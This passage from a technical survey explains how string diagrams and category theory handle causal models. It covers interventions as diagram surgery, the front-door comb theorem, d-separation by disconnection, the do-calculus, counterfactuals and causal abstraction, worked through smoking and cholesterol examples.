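$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{cut}_A(d) &= (\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_A\otimes\mathrm{id}_U)\circ\big((\mathrm{unif}_A\circ\mathrm{discard}_U)\otimes\mathrm{id}_U\big)\circ\mathrm{copy}_U\circ c_U\\
&= (\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_A\otimes\mathrm{id}_U)\circ(\mathrm{unif}_A\otimes c_U) .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because copying U and discarding one copy does nothing. The box c_A and the wire from U into it are gone. The wire from U to B remains, as do both copies of A, one going to B and the other out of the diagram.

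None of this has involved probabilities. To get them, we apply the same functor F as before, with the same tables:

| A | B | F(d), before surgery | F(cut_A(d)), after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.275 |

After surgery, B = 1 has probability 0.325/0.5 = 0.65 when A = 1, and 0.225/0.5 = 0.45 when A = 0. The difference is now 20 points, which matches the mechanism for B. Because A was already a fair coin, the surgery changes only the correlation between A and B, not the probabilities of A = 1 and B = 1.

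The composite F ∘ cut_A is also a functor from Syn(G) to FStoch that preserves all the structure, so it is another Bayesian network on the same graph. Cutting at A again leaves this network unchanged. The arrow from U to A is still there, but the two rows of A's table are now identical, so A no longer depends on U. Lorenz and Tull (2023) remove such idle wires in a separate step, which they call trimming.

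Jacobs and colleagues motivate the uniform distribution with a clinical trial that randomly requires people to smoke or not to smoke. The cut model describes the data from that trial, and comparing the trial's two arms gives the effect of smoking. However, there is no uniform probability distribution on the whole numbers or on the real line, so cut_X has no direct counterpart for variables that range over them.

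### Truncated factorisation

Pearl's formula for do(X = x) keeps every factor of the joint distribution except the one for X:

$$P(V\setminus\{X\}\,;\,do(X=x)) = \prod_{Y\neq X} P(Y\mid\mathrm{Pa}(Y))\Big|_{X=x} .$$

This is the truncated factorisation. It follows from the surgery in two steps. Let d be the network diagram of a model in which all variables are outputs, so that F(d) is the usual product with one factor for each box. The box c_X occurs exactly once in d, so the functor cut_X changes exactly one factor. It turns P(x | pa(X)) into 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of values of X:

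$$F(\mathrm{cut}_X(d))(v) = \frac{1}{|X|}\prod_{Y\neq X} P(y\mid\mathrm{pa}(Y)) .$$

In the cut model, the event X = x has probability 1/|X|, so conditioning on it divides by 1/|X|, which removes the first factor and leaves Pearl's formula. For A = 1 in the example, the formula gives P(u) P(b | 1, u). Setting b = 1 and summing over u gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

Lorenz and Tull point out that Jacobs and colleagues had no way to carry out the conditioning step in diagrams. It becomes unnecessary if one puts the fixed value in place of c_X from the start. Write a : I → A for the state that gives the value a with probability 1. This state is deterministic, so copy_A ∘ a = a ⊗ a, and therefore

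$$(\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_A\otimes\mathrm{id}_U)\circ(a\otimes c_U) = a\otimes\big(c_B\circ(a\otimes c_U)\big) .$$

The copy map sends the value a to two copies of a, so the diagram splits into two disconnected pieces. One is the constant a, and the other is c_B ∘ (a ⊗ c_U), which is the sum over u of P(u) P(b | a, u). In a larger model, every child of X likewise receives its own copy of x, and discarding the output for X leaves the truncated factorisation.

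A random state does not slide through a copy map, because that would replace one sample with two independent ones. When unif_A replaces a, the output A and the value that B receives must be the same sample. The diagram therefore stays connected and B remains correlated with A, as it should in a trial, where each person's recorded arm must match the treatment they received.

### Fixing, opening and replacing

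Besides fixing a value, one can delete the mechanism for X and put nothing in its place. Lorenz and Tull call this opening the model at X. It turns X into an input:

$$\mathrm{open}_A(d) = (\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_A\otimes c_U) : A\to A\otimes B .$$

The result is an open causal model, whose value is a channel. If we also discard the output A, we are left with

$$c_B\circ(\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_U) : A\to B ,$$

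whose table gives B = 1 probability 0.65 for A = 1 and 0.45 for A = 0. This table is what people mean by P(B; do(A)) when they don't specify a value. The observed conditional P(B | A) is a table of the same shape, with 0.85 and 0.25 in the same places, which is one reason why the two are easy to mix up.

The intervention do(A = a) consists of opening the model at A and then feeding in a:

$$\begin{aligned}
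\mathrm{open}_A(d)\circ a &= (\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ\big((\mathrm{copy}_A\circ a)\otimes c_U\big)\\
&= a\otimes\big(c_B\circ(a\otimes c_U)\big) ,
\end{aligned}$$

which is the diagram that we got by substituting a for the mechanism. Feeding in unif_A instead gives cut_A(d). Feeding in a state that equals 1 with probability 0.95 describes an attempt to set A to 1 that sometimes fails. Lorenz and Tull call all of these breaking interventions, because they break the link between A and its causes.

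Opening is not an intervention in their sense, since interventions keep the inputs and outputs of a model and opening adds an input. For the same reason, no functor like cut_A can do it. Such a functor leaves the wires alone, so it turns a diagram from I to A ⊗ B into another diagram from I to A ⊗ B. Opening can also go further than a single variable. If we open the example at both A and U and keep only the output B, all that remains is c_B, so the mechanism of a variable is its response to interventions on all its parents at once. (In the 2026 paper, Lorenz and Tull treat an opened diagram as a query, a question that one can put to a model.)

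Lorenz and Tull (2023) define a general intervention as any change of mechanisms that yields another causal model on the same variables. The new mechanism for X may have different parents from the old one, as long as the arrows still form no cycle. In the example, A could not start to depend on B while B depends on A. They note that this definition covers a change from any model to any other with the same variables. In practice, an intervention changes one or two mechanisms.

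Their main illustration is a health policy. Suppose that a measure against smoking leaves people over 21 unaffected, but that everyone up to that age now refrains from smoking with probability 0.9. The new mechanism for smoking is

$$c'_S(b,\mathrm{age}) = \begin{cases}\text{smoke with probability } 0.1 & \text{if age}\le 21\\ c_S(b) & \text{if age}>21 .\end{cases}$$

This intervention adds an arrow from age to smoking and removes none.

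A similar policy in the U, A, B model would switch A from 1 to 0 half the time and leave A = 0 unchanged. Let η : A → A be the channel that does this. The new mechanism is η ∘ c_A, which still has an input from U. The proportion with A = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the probability of B = 1 falls from 0.55 to 0.5. The policy cuts no wire, so U still confounds A and B. Among those who still have A = 1, U is 1 with probability 0.9, so B = 1 still has probability 0.85. Among those with A = 0, the probability of B = 1 is about 0.38. Comparing the two groups after the policy would still overestimate the effect of A.

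| Operation on A | What stands in the place of c_A | Result | Probability of B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c_A | distribution | 0.55 |
| do(A = 1) | the constant 1 | distribution | 0.65 |
| cut_A | a fair coin | distribution | 0.55 |
| Opening | nothing | channel from A | 0.65 for A = 1, 0.45 for A = 0 |
| The switching policy | η ∘ c_A | distribution | 0.5 |

Only some of these changes are functors on Syn(G), because a functor must send c_A to a diagram that the syntax contains, such as a discard followed by a uniform state. The constant 1 and the channel η are not in Syn(G), so one has to add boxes for them or describe the new model by a new set of tables.

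In the formalism, all of these operations leave the other mechanisms unchanged by definition. Lorenz and Tull distinguish this from the assumption that one can change a mechanism in the real world without disturbing the others, which is called the autonomy of mechanisms. No diagram can rule out such disturbances. For example, a law that made everyone smoke might also change how much people exercise, and the truncated factorisation would then give the wrong cancer rate even if every table had been correct beforehand.

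### Interventions inside the syntax

The functor cut_X turns one diagram into another, but the language of diagrams has no symbol for this surgery. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026) adds one. (The paper extends a 2025 conference paper that did not deal with interventions.) In a graded string diagram, a box can have a grading wire in addition to its input and output wires. The grading wire carries a parameter, which here specifies the intervention to make.

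They work with two-valued variables and introduce one new box, the intervention point ι : A → A, which has a single grading wire. Its setting is either ∗, for "do nothing", or a number p between 0 and 1. Write ι_∗ and ι_p for the box with its setting filled in, and [p] : I → A for the coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The new box obeys three axioms:

$$\iota_* = \mathrm{id}_A,\qquad \iota_p = [p]\circ\mathrm{discard}_A,\qquad \mathrm{discard}_A\circ\iota = \mathrm{discard}_A .$$

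In the third axiom, one discards the setting along with the input, so it makes no difference whether anyone intervened if nobody looks at the result.

In the example, we put the point after the mechanism for A, so ι ∘ c_A replaces c_A in d. The setting ∗ gives the original model, the settings 1 and 0 give do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), and 1/2 gives cut_A. For a setting p, the probability of B = 1 is 0.45 + 0.2p. One diagram therefore represents both the observational model and a family of interventional models.

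Sarkis and Zanasi list two advantages of intervention points over the surgery functor. The first is that p can be chosen freely, whereas cut_X always uses the uniform distribution. The second is that an intervention can target a single occurrence of a box, whereas a functor must map every occurrence the same way. In the diagram for twins, (c_S ⊗ c_S) ∘ copy_B, smoking is sampled separately for each twin from the same gene. Applying cut_S randomises smoking for both twins, and no functor on this syntax can randomise it for only one. With an intervention point, we can intervene on the first twin alone by writing ((ι ∘ c_S) ⊗ c_S) ∘ copy_B.

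We can also put the point on a single copy of a variable. If we put it on the copy of A that goes to B, the output still records the value A took without the intervention. Setting this copy to 0 lowers the rate of B = 1 among those with A = 1 from 0.85 to 0.65. This drop is the effect of removing A's influence on B for exactly those people, whereas do(A = 0) applies to everyone.

An ordinary channel could represent most of this without grading. One such channel is a switch with two inputs, the current value of A and a setting from {∗, 0, 1}. It outputs the value of A if the setting is ∗ and the setting itself otherwise. Feeding a coin into the second input reproduces every ι_p. Grading adds notation that separates what an experimenter chooses from what happens by chance.

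The settings can only leave a wire alone or cut it, so the method cannot express the age-dependent smoking policy. The outcome of one part of a diagram also cannot influence a later intervention, though Sarkis and Zanasi list this as future work. They leave open whether their axioms suffice to prove every true equation between such diagrams. The category in which they interpret the diagrams is larger than necessary. For instance, it contains a process that outputs 1 when left alone and 0 under every possible intervention, and they show that no diagram produces it.

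### Interventions as natural transformations

Causal models are functors, so an intervention might be a natural transformation from the old model to the new one. *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes interventions this way. A topos is a category that resembles the category of sets enough to have its own logic, and Mahadevan has used topoi for causal models since 2025. Most of the construction isn't needed here, because the question of whether interventions are natural transformations already arises for finite sets and the graph X → Y.

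Mahadevan's category for this graph has the two objects X and Y and a single arrow f between them. A model F consists of two finite sets and the table F(f) = P(Y | X). Write F′ for the model after an intervention on X. A natural transformation η from F to F′ then has to satisfy one equation:

$$\eta_Y\circ F(f) = F'(f)\circ\eta_X .$$

Under Pearl's do(X = x), the mechanism for Y stays the same, so F′(f) = F(f). The mechanism for X changes, but this category has no arrow for it. F′ is therefore the same functor as F, the identity maps satisfy the equation, and F′ does not represent the intervention.

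Mahadevan instead replaces the arrow out of X with a constant table built from the new distribution μ_X. This has two problems. The arrow has to end in Y, but μ_X is a distribution on X. Any constant table from X to Y would also make Y independent of X, whereas do(X = x) should remove the influences on X and preserve the influence of X on Y.

We can try to repair the idea by using Syn(X → Y), which does have a box c_X : I → X. There are now two equations, one for each box:

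$$\eta_X\circ F(c_X) = x,\qquad \eta_Y\circ F(c_Y) = F(c_Y)\circ\eta_X .$$

If every value of X has positive probability, the first equation forces η_X to send all of them to x. The second then requires η_Y to turn the row P(Y | x′) into the row P(Y | x) for every x′. Suppose that Y = 1 has probability 0.65 when X = 1 and 0.45 when X = 0, and that we intervene with do(X = 1). Let s and t be the probabilities with which η_Y sends 1 and 0, respectively, to 1. Then

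$$0.65s + 0.35t = 0.65,\qquad 0.45s + 0.55t = 0.65 ,$$

and the only solution is s = t = 0.65. So η_Y ignores the old value of Y and draws a new one from the interventional distribution. One has to know the effect of the intervention already in order to write η_Y down.

This η_Y is random, so it is not compatible with copying. If we insist on compatibility, as one normally does in a Markov category, there is no natural transformation from F to F′ in this example. If we give up compatibility, there are far too many. For any two models F and G on this graph, the maps

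$$\eta_X = G(c_X)\circ\mathrm{discard}_X,\qquad \eta_Y = G(c_Y)\circ G(c_X)\circ\mathrm{discard}_Y$$

satisfy both equations, because discarding the output of a channel equals discarding its input. The existence of a natural transformation then says nothing about whether an intervention leads from F to G. On the causal graph, naturality does not capture do. The surgery functor succeeds because it changes the diagram before F turns it into probabilities, while a natural transformation can only process the values that F has already produced.

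The objection does not affect Mahadevan's main results. They concern models that vary across regimes, such as different laboratories, and when causal conclusions that hold in each regime combine into one that holds overall. Within each regime, Mahadevan uses Pearl's replacement of mechanisms, and the paper's summary also defines interventions that way. Naturality also makes sense here when applied to regimes instead of variables. It requires that intervening on a model and then restricting it to a narrower regime give the same result as restricting first and then intervening.

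## Proving causal facts with diagrams

Surgery gives the effect of an intervention if one knows every mechanism. Usually one has only a graph, which may include hidden variables, and data on the observed variables. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) calls an effect identifiable if the observed distribution determines it uniquely, regardless of how the hidden variables behave. Researchers have used string diagrams to prove results about identification, conditional independence, Pearl's do-calculus and counterfactuals. Many of these results were already known in some form, so it matters how much the diagrams add.

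### Smoking, tar and a comb

Jacobs and colleagues use Pearl's example of a scientist and a tobacco company. The scientist points out that smokers get more cancer. The company replies that a hidden factor may cause both smoking and cancer, and data on those two variables alone cannot show whether it does. So the scientist also measures tar. The graph is the same as in the earlier smoking example, with B hidden, and it makes two substantial assumptions: smoking affects cancer only through tar, and B affects tar only through smoking.

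These are the paper's invented data:

| S | T | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Among smokers 68% have cancer, and among non-smokers 19%.

Now take the box for tar out of the diagram. One piece is the box itself, g = c_T : S → T. The other piece is everything else, with a hole where the box used to be:

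$$f = (\mathrm{id}_S\otimes c_L)\circ(\mathrm{swap}\otimes\mathrm{id}_B)\circ\big(\mathrm{id}_T\otimes((c_S\otimes\mathrm{id}_B)\circ\mathrm{copy}_B\circ c_B)\big) : T\to S\otimes L .$$

This piece draws B, outputs S, waits for a value of T, and then outputs L. Discarding L removes the box c_L, and T then has no effect on what remains:

$$(\mathrm{id}_S\otimes\mathrm{discard}_L)\circ f = f'\otimes\mathrm{discard}_T ,$$

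where f′ is a distribution on S. A channel with this property is a comb, after the shape people draw for it, with the hole between two teeth. Putting the pieces back together gives the observed distribution,

$$\omega(s,t,l) = f(s,l\mid t)\,g(t\mid s) .$$

The output S of f goes into g, and the output T of g goes back into f. For arbitrary channels, such a loop may not define a probability distribution. For example, if f always returned the opposite of T and g copied its input, no values of S and T would satisfy both channels, and the total probability would be 0. A comb avoids this because it outputs S before it receives T.

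Jacobs and colleagues prove that if every entry of ω is positive, exactly one comb f and one channel g satisfy the equation. Summing over l and using the comb property gives P(s, t) = f′(s) g(t | s), so g must be P(t | s). Then f must be ω(s, t, l)/g(t | s), and the division is allowed because g has no zeros. The true mechanisms also form such a pair, so the pair computed from the data is the true one. We therefore know f as a whole, but c_B, c_S and c_L inside it remain unknown.

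To intervene, discard the S that comes out of f and feed the chosen value s into g:

$$P(l\,;\,do(S=s)) = \sum_t g(t\mid s)\sum_{s'} f(s',l\mid t) = \sum_t P(t\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s')\,P(l\mid s',t) .$$

This is Pearl's front-door formula. In the data, 59% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar. The inner sum gives a cancer rate of 76% with tar and 23% without. The cancer rate would therefore be 54% if everyone smoked and 25% if nobody did. Smoking thus accounts for 29 of the 49 percentage points between the observed cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers.

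The split exists for every positive ω, so these data cannot confirm the graph. If smoking also caused cancer directly and there were no hidden factor, the same table would imply an effect of 49 points.

Without the positivity condition, the observed distribution may not determine the interventional rates. In the earlier invented population, every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, so half the entries of ω are zero. Cancer rates were 0.62 for smokers and 0.18 for non-smokers, and the true interventional rates were 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose instead that a hidden factor determines who smokes and also sets the cancer rate at 0.62 or 0.18, regardless of tar. This model fits the same graph and gives the same observed distribution, but smoking has no effect and the cancer rate is 0.4 under either intervention.

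The method works for any single variable X if one can draw the diagram in two pieces, with every box fed by X in one, the box for X in the other, and only observed wires connecting them. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published an equivalent condition in 2002: no chain of hidden common causes links X to any of its children. They also proved that this condition is necessary for identifying the effect of X on all the other variables together, a question Jacobs and colleagues left for later. Jacobs and colleagues thought their version was slightly more general because it allows hidden variables to have causes of their own, but Lorenz and Tull (2023) correct this. Thomas Richardson and colleagues proved that identifiability depends only on a reduced graph of the observed variables, which marks where those variables may share hidden causes, so the comb theorem is a new proof of a known result.

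Lorenz and Tull do extend it to other interventions. Suppose a campaign persuades half of all smokers to stop before tar builds up. One puts the corresponding channel η between the S that comes out of f and the input of g:

$$P(l\,;\,\eta) = \sum_{s,s^*,t} f(s,l\mid t)\,\eta(s^*\mid s)\,g(t\mid s^*) .$$

With the data above, the overall cancer rate falls from 37% to 31%.

They also found a gap in a textbook example. Let X cause Z and Z cause Y, with a hidden common cause of X and Z. The standard answer is that P(Y | Z = z; do(X = x)) equals P(Y | Z = z). In their diagrams, conditioning is a box around part of the diagram that rescales its total to 1, or returns zero if the total is zero. Here the total is the probability of z under do(X = x), which is not identifiable. If it is zero, the left-hand side is undefined. The probability of z under do(X = x) is at least P(x, z), so this can only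 happen if x and z never occur together in the data. The gap therefore disappears when every combination of values has positive probability.

*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) addresses the problem that Jacobs and colleagues solved with combs. It develops rules for a notation with shaded boxes and bent wires, in which conditioning is part of the diagram. It also defines full support for channels as well as distributions.

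### Independence as disconnection

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if one can generate Z first and then produce X and Y from separate copies of it:

$$\omega = (h\otimes\mathrm{id}_Z\otimes k)\circ\mathrm{copy}^{(3)}_Z\circ\omega_Z ,$$

where copy⁽³⁾ makes three copies, and h : Z → X and k : Z → Y are channels. In FStoch this says that P(x, y, z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) P(z).

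The usual test for reading such independences off a DAG is d-separation, which is correct but hard to remember. One checks whether Z blocks every path between X and Y, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A vertex in Z blocks a path unless two of the path's arrows meet there head to head. A head-to-head vertex blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is in Z.

Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, replace it with three operations on the diagram. Discard every output except X, Y and Z, and erase any box whose outputs all go to discards. Remove the wires in Z, including all their branches. Then see whether X and Y are still connected. The smoking diagram shows each kind of case:

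| Question | Outputs discarded | Wires removed | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and B, given S | L, so c_L disappears | S | disconnected |
| T and B, given S and L | none | S, L | c_L connects T and B |
| S and L, given T and B | none | T, B | disconnected |
| S and L, given T | B, but its wire stays | T | B connects c_S and c_L |

In the second row, tar and the gene become dependent because both are possible explanations of the same cancer. The path test needs a special clause for this. In the diagram, the box c_L has wires from both T and B, so it connects them as long as it is present.

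Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with d-separation on every DAG. They point out that an existing connectedness test for graphs needs an extra step, which joins all the parents of each variable. Their test doesn't need this step because each variable's box in a string diagram already joins its parents.

Their main theorem concerns a diagram in which every variable is an output and no box occurs twice. For a map in a Markov category that has conditionals, three statements are equivalent:

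- some functor sends the diagram to this map;
- whenever the test disconnects two sets of outputs, the map makes them conditionally independent;
- the outputs of each box are independent of everything that is not downstream of them, given the inputs of the box.

(If the diagram has inputs, they have to be in the second or third of the sets X, Y and Z, because the definition of independence is then no longer symmetric.)

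A Markov category has conditionals if every map f : A → X ⊗ Y can produce its outputs one after the other. That is, there is a map f|_X : X ⊗ A → Y with

$$f = (\mathrm{id}_X\otimes f|_X)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_X\otimes\mathrm{id}_A)\circ(f_X\otimes\mathrm{id}_A)\circ\mathrm{copy}_A ,$$

where f_X is f with Y discarded. In FStoch this is the equation f(x, y | a) = f_X(x | a) f|_X(y | x, a), and one can fill in any probabilities for values x that never occur.

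The chain X → Z → Y shows why the theorem needs conditionals. The model produces Z from X, but the definition of independence requires a box that produces X from Z, so the first box has to be reversed, as in Bayes' rule. The category of diagrams Syn(G) has no such reversed box, so the independence has to be proved in the target category. Conditionals are needed only to get from the model to the independences. The converse, that the independences imply the map fits the diagram, holds in any Markov category.

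FStoch and the category of Gaussian channels both have conditionals. So do channels between standard Borel spaces, which include the real line and most spaces in applied statistics, but Stoch, which allows every measurable space, does not. Fritz and Klingler also prove that conditionals exist for functions between finite sets and for possibilistic channels, which specify only which outcomes can occur. In a possibilistic smoking model, the first row of the table therefore means that if a tar level and a gene are each possible for someone with a given smoking habit, they are possible together.

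The theorem was already known for discrete variables, and other authors had extended it to standard Borel spaces. Fritz and Klingler's version is more general because one proof covers both settings, as well as channels with inputs and boxes with several outputs. For example, suppose one box produces Z₁ and Z₂, X depends only on Z₁, and Y depends only on Z₂. A distribution fits this diagram exactly when X is independent of Y and Z₂ given Z₁, and Y is independent of X and Z₁ given Z₂.

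The theorem is still limited when a diagram has hidden variables or repeated boxes. In both cases the independences follow from the diagram, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are enough for a model to fit it. In the diagram for twins, each twin's smoking is independent of the other's given their gene. That would remain true if one twin smoked far more readily than the other, which the diagram rules out by using the same box for both. Fritz and Klingler leave repeated boxes as an open question.

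### The do-calculus with and without probabilities

Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, has three rules for rewriting expressions that mix observations and interventions. The first removes an irrelevant observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third removes an irrelevant intervention. Yin and Zhang ask how much of the calculus holds for diagrams before anyone assigns probabilities to them.

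For disjoint sets of variables u and w, write [w ‖ u] : u → w for the diagram that one gets by opening the model at u and keeping only the outputs w. In the smoking model,

$$[L\,\|\,S] = c_L\circ(c_T\otimes c_B),\qquad [L\,\|\,T] = c_L\circ(\mathrm{id}_T\otimes c_B) .$$

Yin and Zhang prove two main facts about these diagrams. The first is screening-off:

$$[w\,\|\,v,u] = \mathrm{discard}_v\otimes[w\,\|\,u]$$

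holds exactly when every directed path from v to w goes through u. So once we set the tar level, also setting smoking makes no difference to cancer. The second is decomposition:

$$[v,w\,\|\,u] = (\mathrm{id}_v\otimes[w\,\|\,v,u])\circ(\mathrm{copy}_v\otimes\mathrm{id}_u)\circ([v\,\|\,u]\otimes\mathrm{id}_u)\circ\mathrm{copy}_u .$$

The joint effect of u on v and w can sometimes be split into the effect of u on v, followed by the effect of u and v together on w. This holds exactly when u blocks every directed path from w to v and every pair of separate paths from a common cause to v and w. When both conditions hold, v and w are conditionally independent given u.

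Any functor carries these equations over to its target, so they hold in every causal model on the graph, whether or not the model is probabilistic. The "only if" halves hold for diagrams but can fail in a particular model, which may satisfy an equation that the graph does not guarantee. For example, deterministic models always satisfy decomposition.

The front-door formula shows where diagrams alone stop being enough. Its first step is the equation [L ‖ S] = [L ‖ T] ∘ [T ‖ S], which in FStoch reads

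$$P(l\,;\,do(s)) = \sum_t P(t\,;\,do(s))\,P(l\,;\,do(t)) .$$

This needs only the wiring. Next, we have to express both factors by observed quantities. For the first, decomposition gives P(s, t) = P(s) P(t; do(s)), and dividing by P(s) gives P(t; do(s)) = P(t | s). The division requires that P(s) is positive. The second factor requires

$$P(l\mid s'\,;\,do(t)) = P(l\mid s',t) ,$$

where S is observed on both sides. Pearl's second rule allows such extra observed variables, but Yin and Zhang's version does not, so it does not give this step directly.

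Yin and Zhang nevertheless show that their rules are as strong as Pearl's once one adds ordinary probability calculus and assumes that all probabilities are positive. Let pa be the parents of a variable V, and let nd be all the variables that V does not influence. The exchange rule gives

$$P(V\,;\,do(pa)) = P(V\mid pa),\qquad P(V\,;\,do(nd)) = P(V\mid nd) .$$

Screening-off makes the two left-hand sides equal, so P(V | nd) = P(V | pa). Given its parents, each variable is therefore independent of the other variables it does not influence, and the joint distribution factorises along the graph. After an intervention, the same argument gives the truncated factorisation, from which Pearl's full rules follow.

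In the smoking model, this indirect route goes through the hidden variable B. Because T and B are independent given S,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s')P(l\mid s',t) = \sum_{s'}P(s')\sum_b P(b\mid s')P(l\mid t,b) = \sum_b P(b)P(l\mid t,b) ,$$

and the last expression is P(l; do(t)).

The rules for diagrams, with their exact conditions, are new and more general than Pearl's. For Bayesian networks they identify no effect that Pearl's rules could not. Their advantage there is that they separate the causal part of an argument from the part that is only probability. (As *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* shows, the do-calculus can also be applied to a graph of clustered variables.)

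### Counterfactuals and shared noise

Suppose Mary did not take an aspirin last night and woke up with a headache. Would she have had the headache if she had taken the aspirin? Answering this question requires a structural causal model, as the earlier two-bit example showed. Lorenz and Tull express such questions as diagrams.

Let X say whether Mary takes an aspirin and Y whether she has a headache. Let λ be the distribution of all the noise U, let F be the deterministic rest of the model, and let F₁ be F after the intervention do(X = 1). The two worlds together are

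$$(F\otimes F_1)\circ\mathrm{copy}_U\circ\lambda .$$

We copy the noise to express "all else being equal." We then condition on X = 0 and Y = 1 in the first world, and in the second we discard X and read off Y.

Suppose trials find headaches in 50% of people without aspirin and 20% with it. Let a be the proportion who get a headache either way. Then 0.5 − a get one only without aspirin, and Mary must belong to one of these two groups. The probability that she would still have had a headache with aspirin is a/0.5. Any a from 0 to 0.2 is consistent with the trials, so this probability can be anything from 0 to 40%.

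If each world had its own independent noise, λ ⊗ λ, instead of a copy of the same noise, the facts about Mary would carry no information about the second world, and the answer would always be 20%. Lorenz and Tull also use the diagram to argue against reading a counterfactual as a question about what would happen if one intervened. Discarding the actual world instead of conditioning on it leaves only the ordinary effect of the intervention.

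A counterfactual question can involve more than two worlds. In an example from Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, a patient took certain doses of two drugs, X and D, and we know how an intermediate symptom Z responds to that dose of D. We ask how likely another symptom would be if the dose of X had been different. This involves the actual world, a world with the other dose of X, and a world in which someone sets D to the dose the patient took.

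Lorenz and Tull give an algorithm that simplifies such diagrams. It applies the defining equation of deterministic maps from right to left, merging copies of a function in different worlds when they receive the same input. In the drug example, the boxes for Z all receive the same dose of D, so they merge. After all the merges, no background noise connects the worlds, and one can compute each remaining piece from observations and experiments. In Mary's case, the two boxes for headache receive different values of X, so they cannot merge. Their shared noise stays in the diagram, and the counterfactual is not identifiable.

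A second algorithm checks for this and for one other obstacle, where a hidden common cause connects boxes that need conflicting values of the same variable. Lorenz and Tull prove that its positive answers are correct. They rely on Shpitser and Pearl's work, the source of their main ideas, to show that its negative answers are also correct. Their definition of a counterfactual is more general than usual because it does not require ordinary probabilities, but the identification method is a translation of a known one.

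### Algorithms that already exist

Diagrammatic proofs are not needed to decide whether an ordinary causal effect is identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm already does this, and Lorenz and Tull accept that the problem is solved. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) uses another complete procedure, which handles variables one at a time. Each step deletes the arrows into one variable, keeps that variable in the graph as fixed, and divides the distribution by a conditional probability. The comb theorem is narrower, since it covers one intervened variable and gives only a sufficient condition. Lorenz and Tull work through several harder examples by hand but have no general diagrammatic criterion, and they doubt that a single shape of diagram could characterise all identifiable effects.

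The main reply is that a proof about diagrams holds in many settings. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) lists this among the advantages of string diagrams, although it uses them for the probability calculus and still manipulates graphs for the causal part. The reply is convincing for conditional independence, where Fritz and Klingler replace several proofs with one, and for Yin and Zhang's two rules.

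The case for general diagrammatic proofs is weaker for identification. If we can rewrite an effect in terms of observed quantities using only the general rules for diagrams and conditioning, the result holds in every category that has those rules. But the comb theorem divides by probabilities, so it requires positive numerical entries. Showing that an effect is not identifiable requires two models that agree on the data and disagree on the effect, and a category may not contain enough maps to build them. Jacobs and colleagues hoped to extend their method to quantum processes, but the usual copy maps do not exist there.

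## Abstraction defined without category theory

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when a summary of a causal model is itself a causal model. The definition needs only a function that summarises states, the probability distributions of the original and summary models, and a list of interventions, so it can be stated without category theory. The paper uses the example of total cholesterol, which doctors treated as a cause of heart disease for much of the twentieth century. Some diet trials found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found a reduction. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can have the same effect on the total and opposite effects on heart disease.

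### Exact transformations

Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. Each has a list of allowed interventions, which can omit interventions nobody can perform. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, people can remove a light bulb but have no access to the switch, so the list contains do(bulb = off) but not do(bulb = on).

The abstraction map τ turns each state of L, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of H. A second function, ω, turns each allowed intervention on L into an allowed intervention on H. Write P_L^i for the distribution over the states of L under the intervention i. Then H is an exact transformation of L under τ if there is some ω such that, for every allowed i,

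$$\tau\circ P_L^{\,i} = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} .$$

In its plainest form, the consistency equation requires that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the outcome give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple model.

The function ω must satisfy two conditions. Every allowed intervention on H must come from at least one on L, since otherwise H would make predictions about actions that nobody can carry out. And ω must preserve order, which means that if j makes the same settings as i and also fixes further variables, ω(j) must extend ω(i) in the same way. Without this second condition, ω could send compatible interventions on L to contradictory ones on H. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and H records only their sum. Then do(X₂ = 0) makes the sum 1, and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) makes it 0. The probabilities match if ω sends these to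 do(sum = 1) and do(sum = 0), but those two interventions contradict each other, even though the second intervention on L only adds a step to the first.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications are exact. One can drop variables on which nobody intervenes, provided the model has no cycles. One can replace a certain kind of process in time with a model of its equilibrium, which may contain cycles even though the process does not. And one can sometimes replace groups of variables with their averages. Suppose n causes W_j act on m effects,

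$$Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}W_j + \text{noise} .$$

If every column of A has the same sum a, meaning every cause has the same total effect, then the average effect is na/m times the average cause, plus noise. (The paper prints a/m, omitting the n.) The allowed interventions set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. Fixing a single cause would usually leave the average cause random, so no do-intervention on the average would match it.

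### Merging two values

The cholesterol problem can arise even when τ merges values of only one variable. Take the chain X → Y → Z, where X and Z are bits and Y has the values 0, 1 and 2. Let τ leave X and Z unchanged, map Y = 0 to "low", and map both Y = 1 and Y = 2 to "high".

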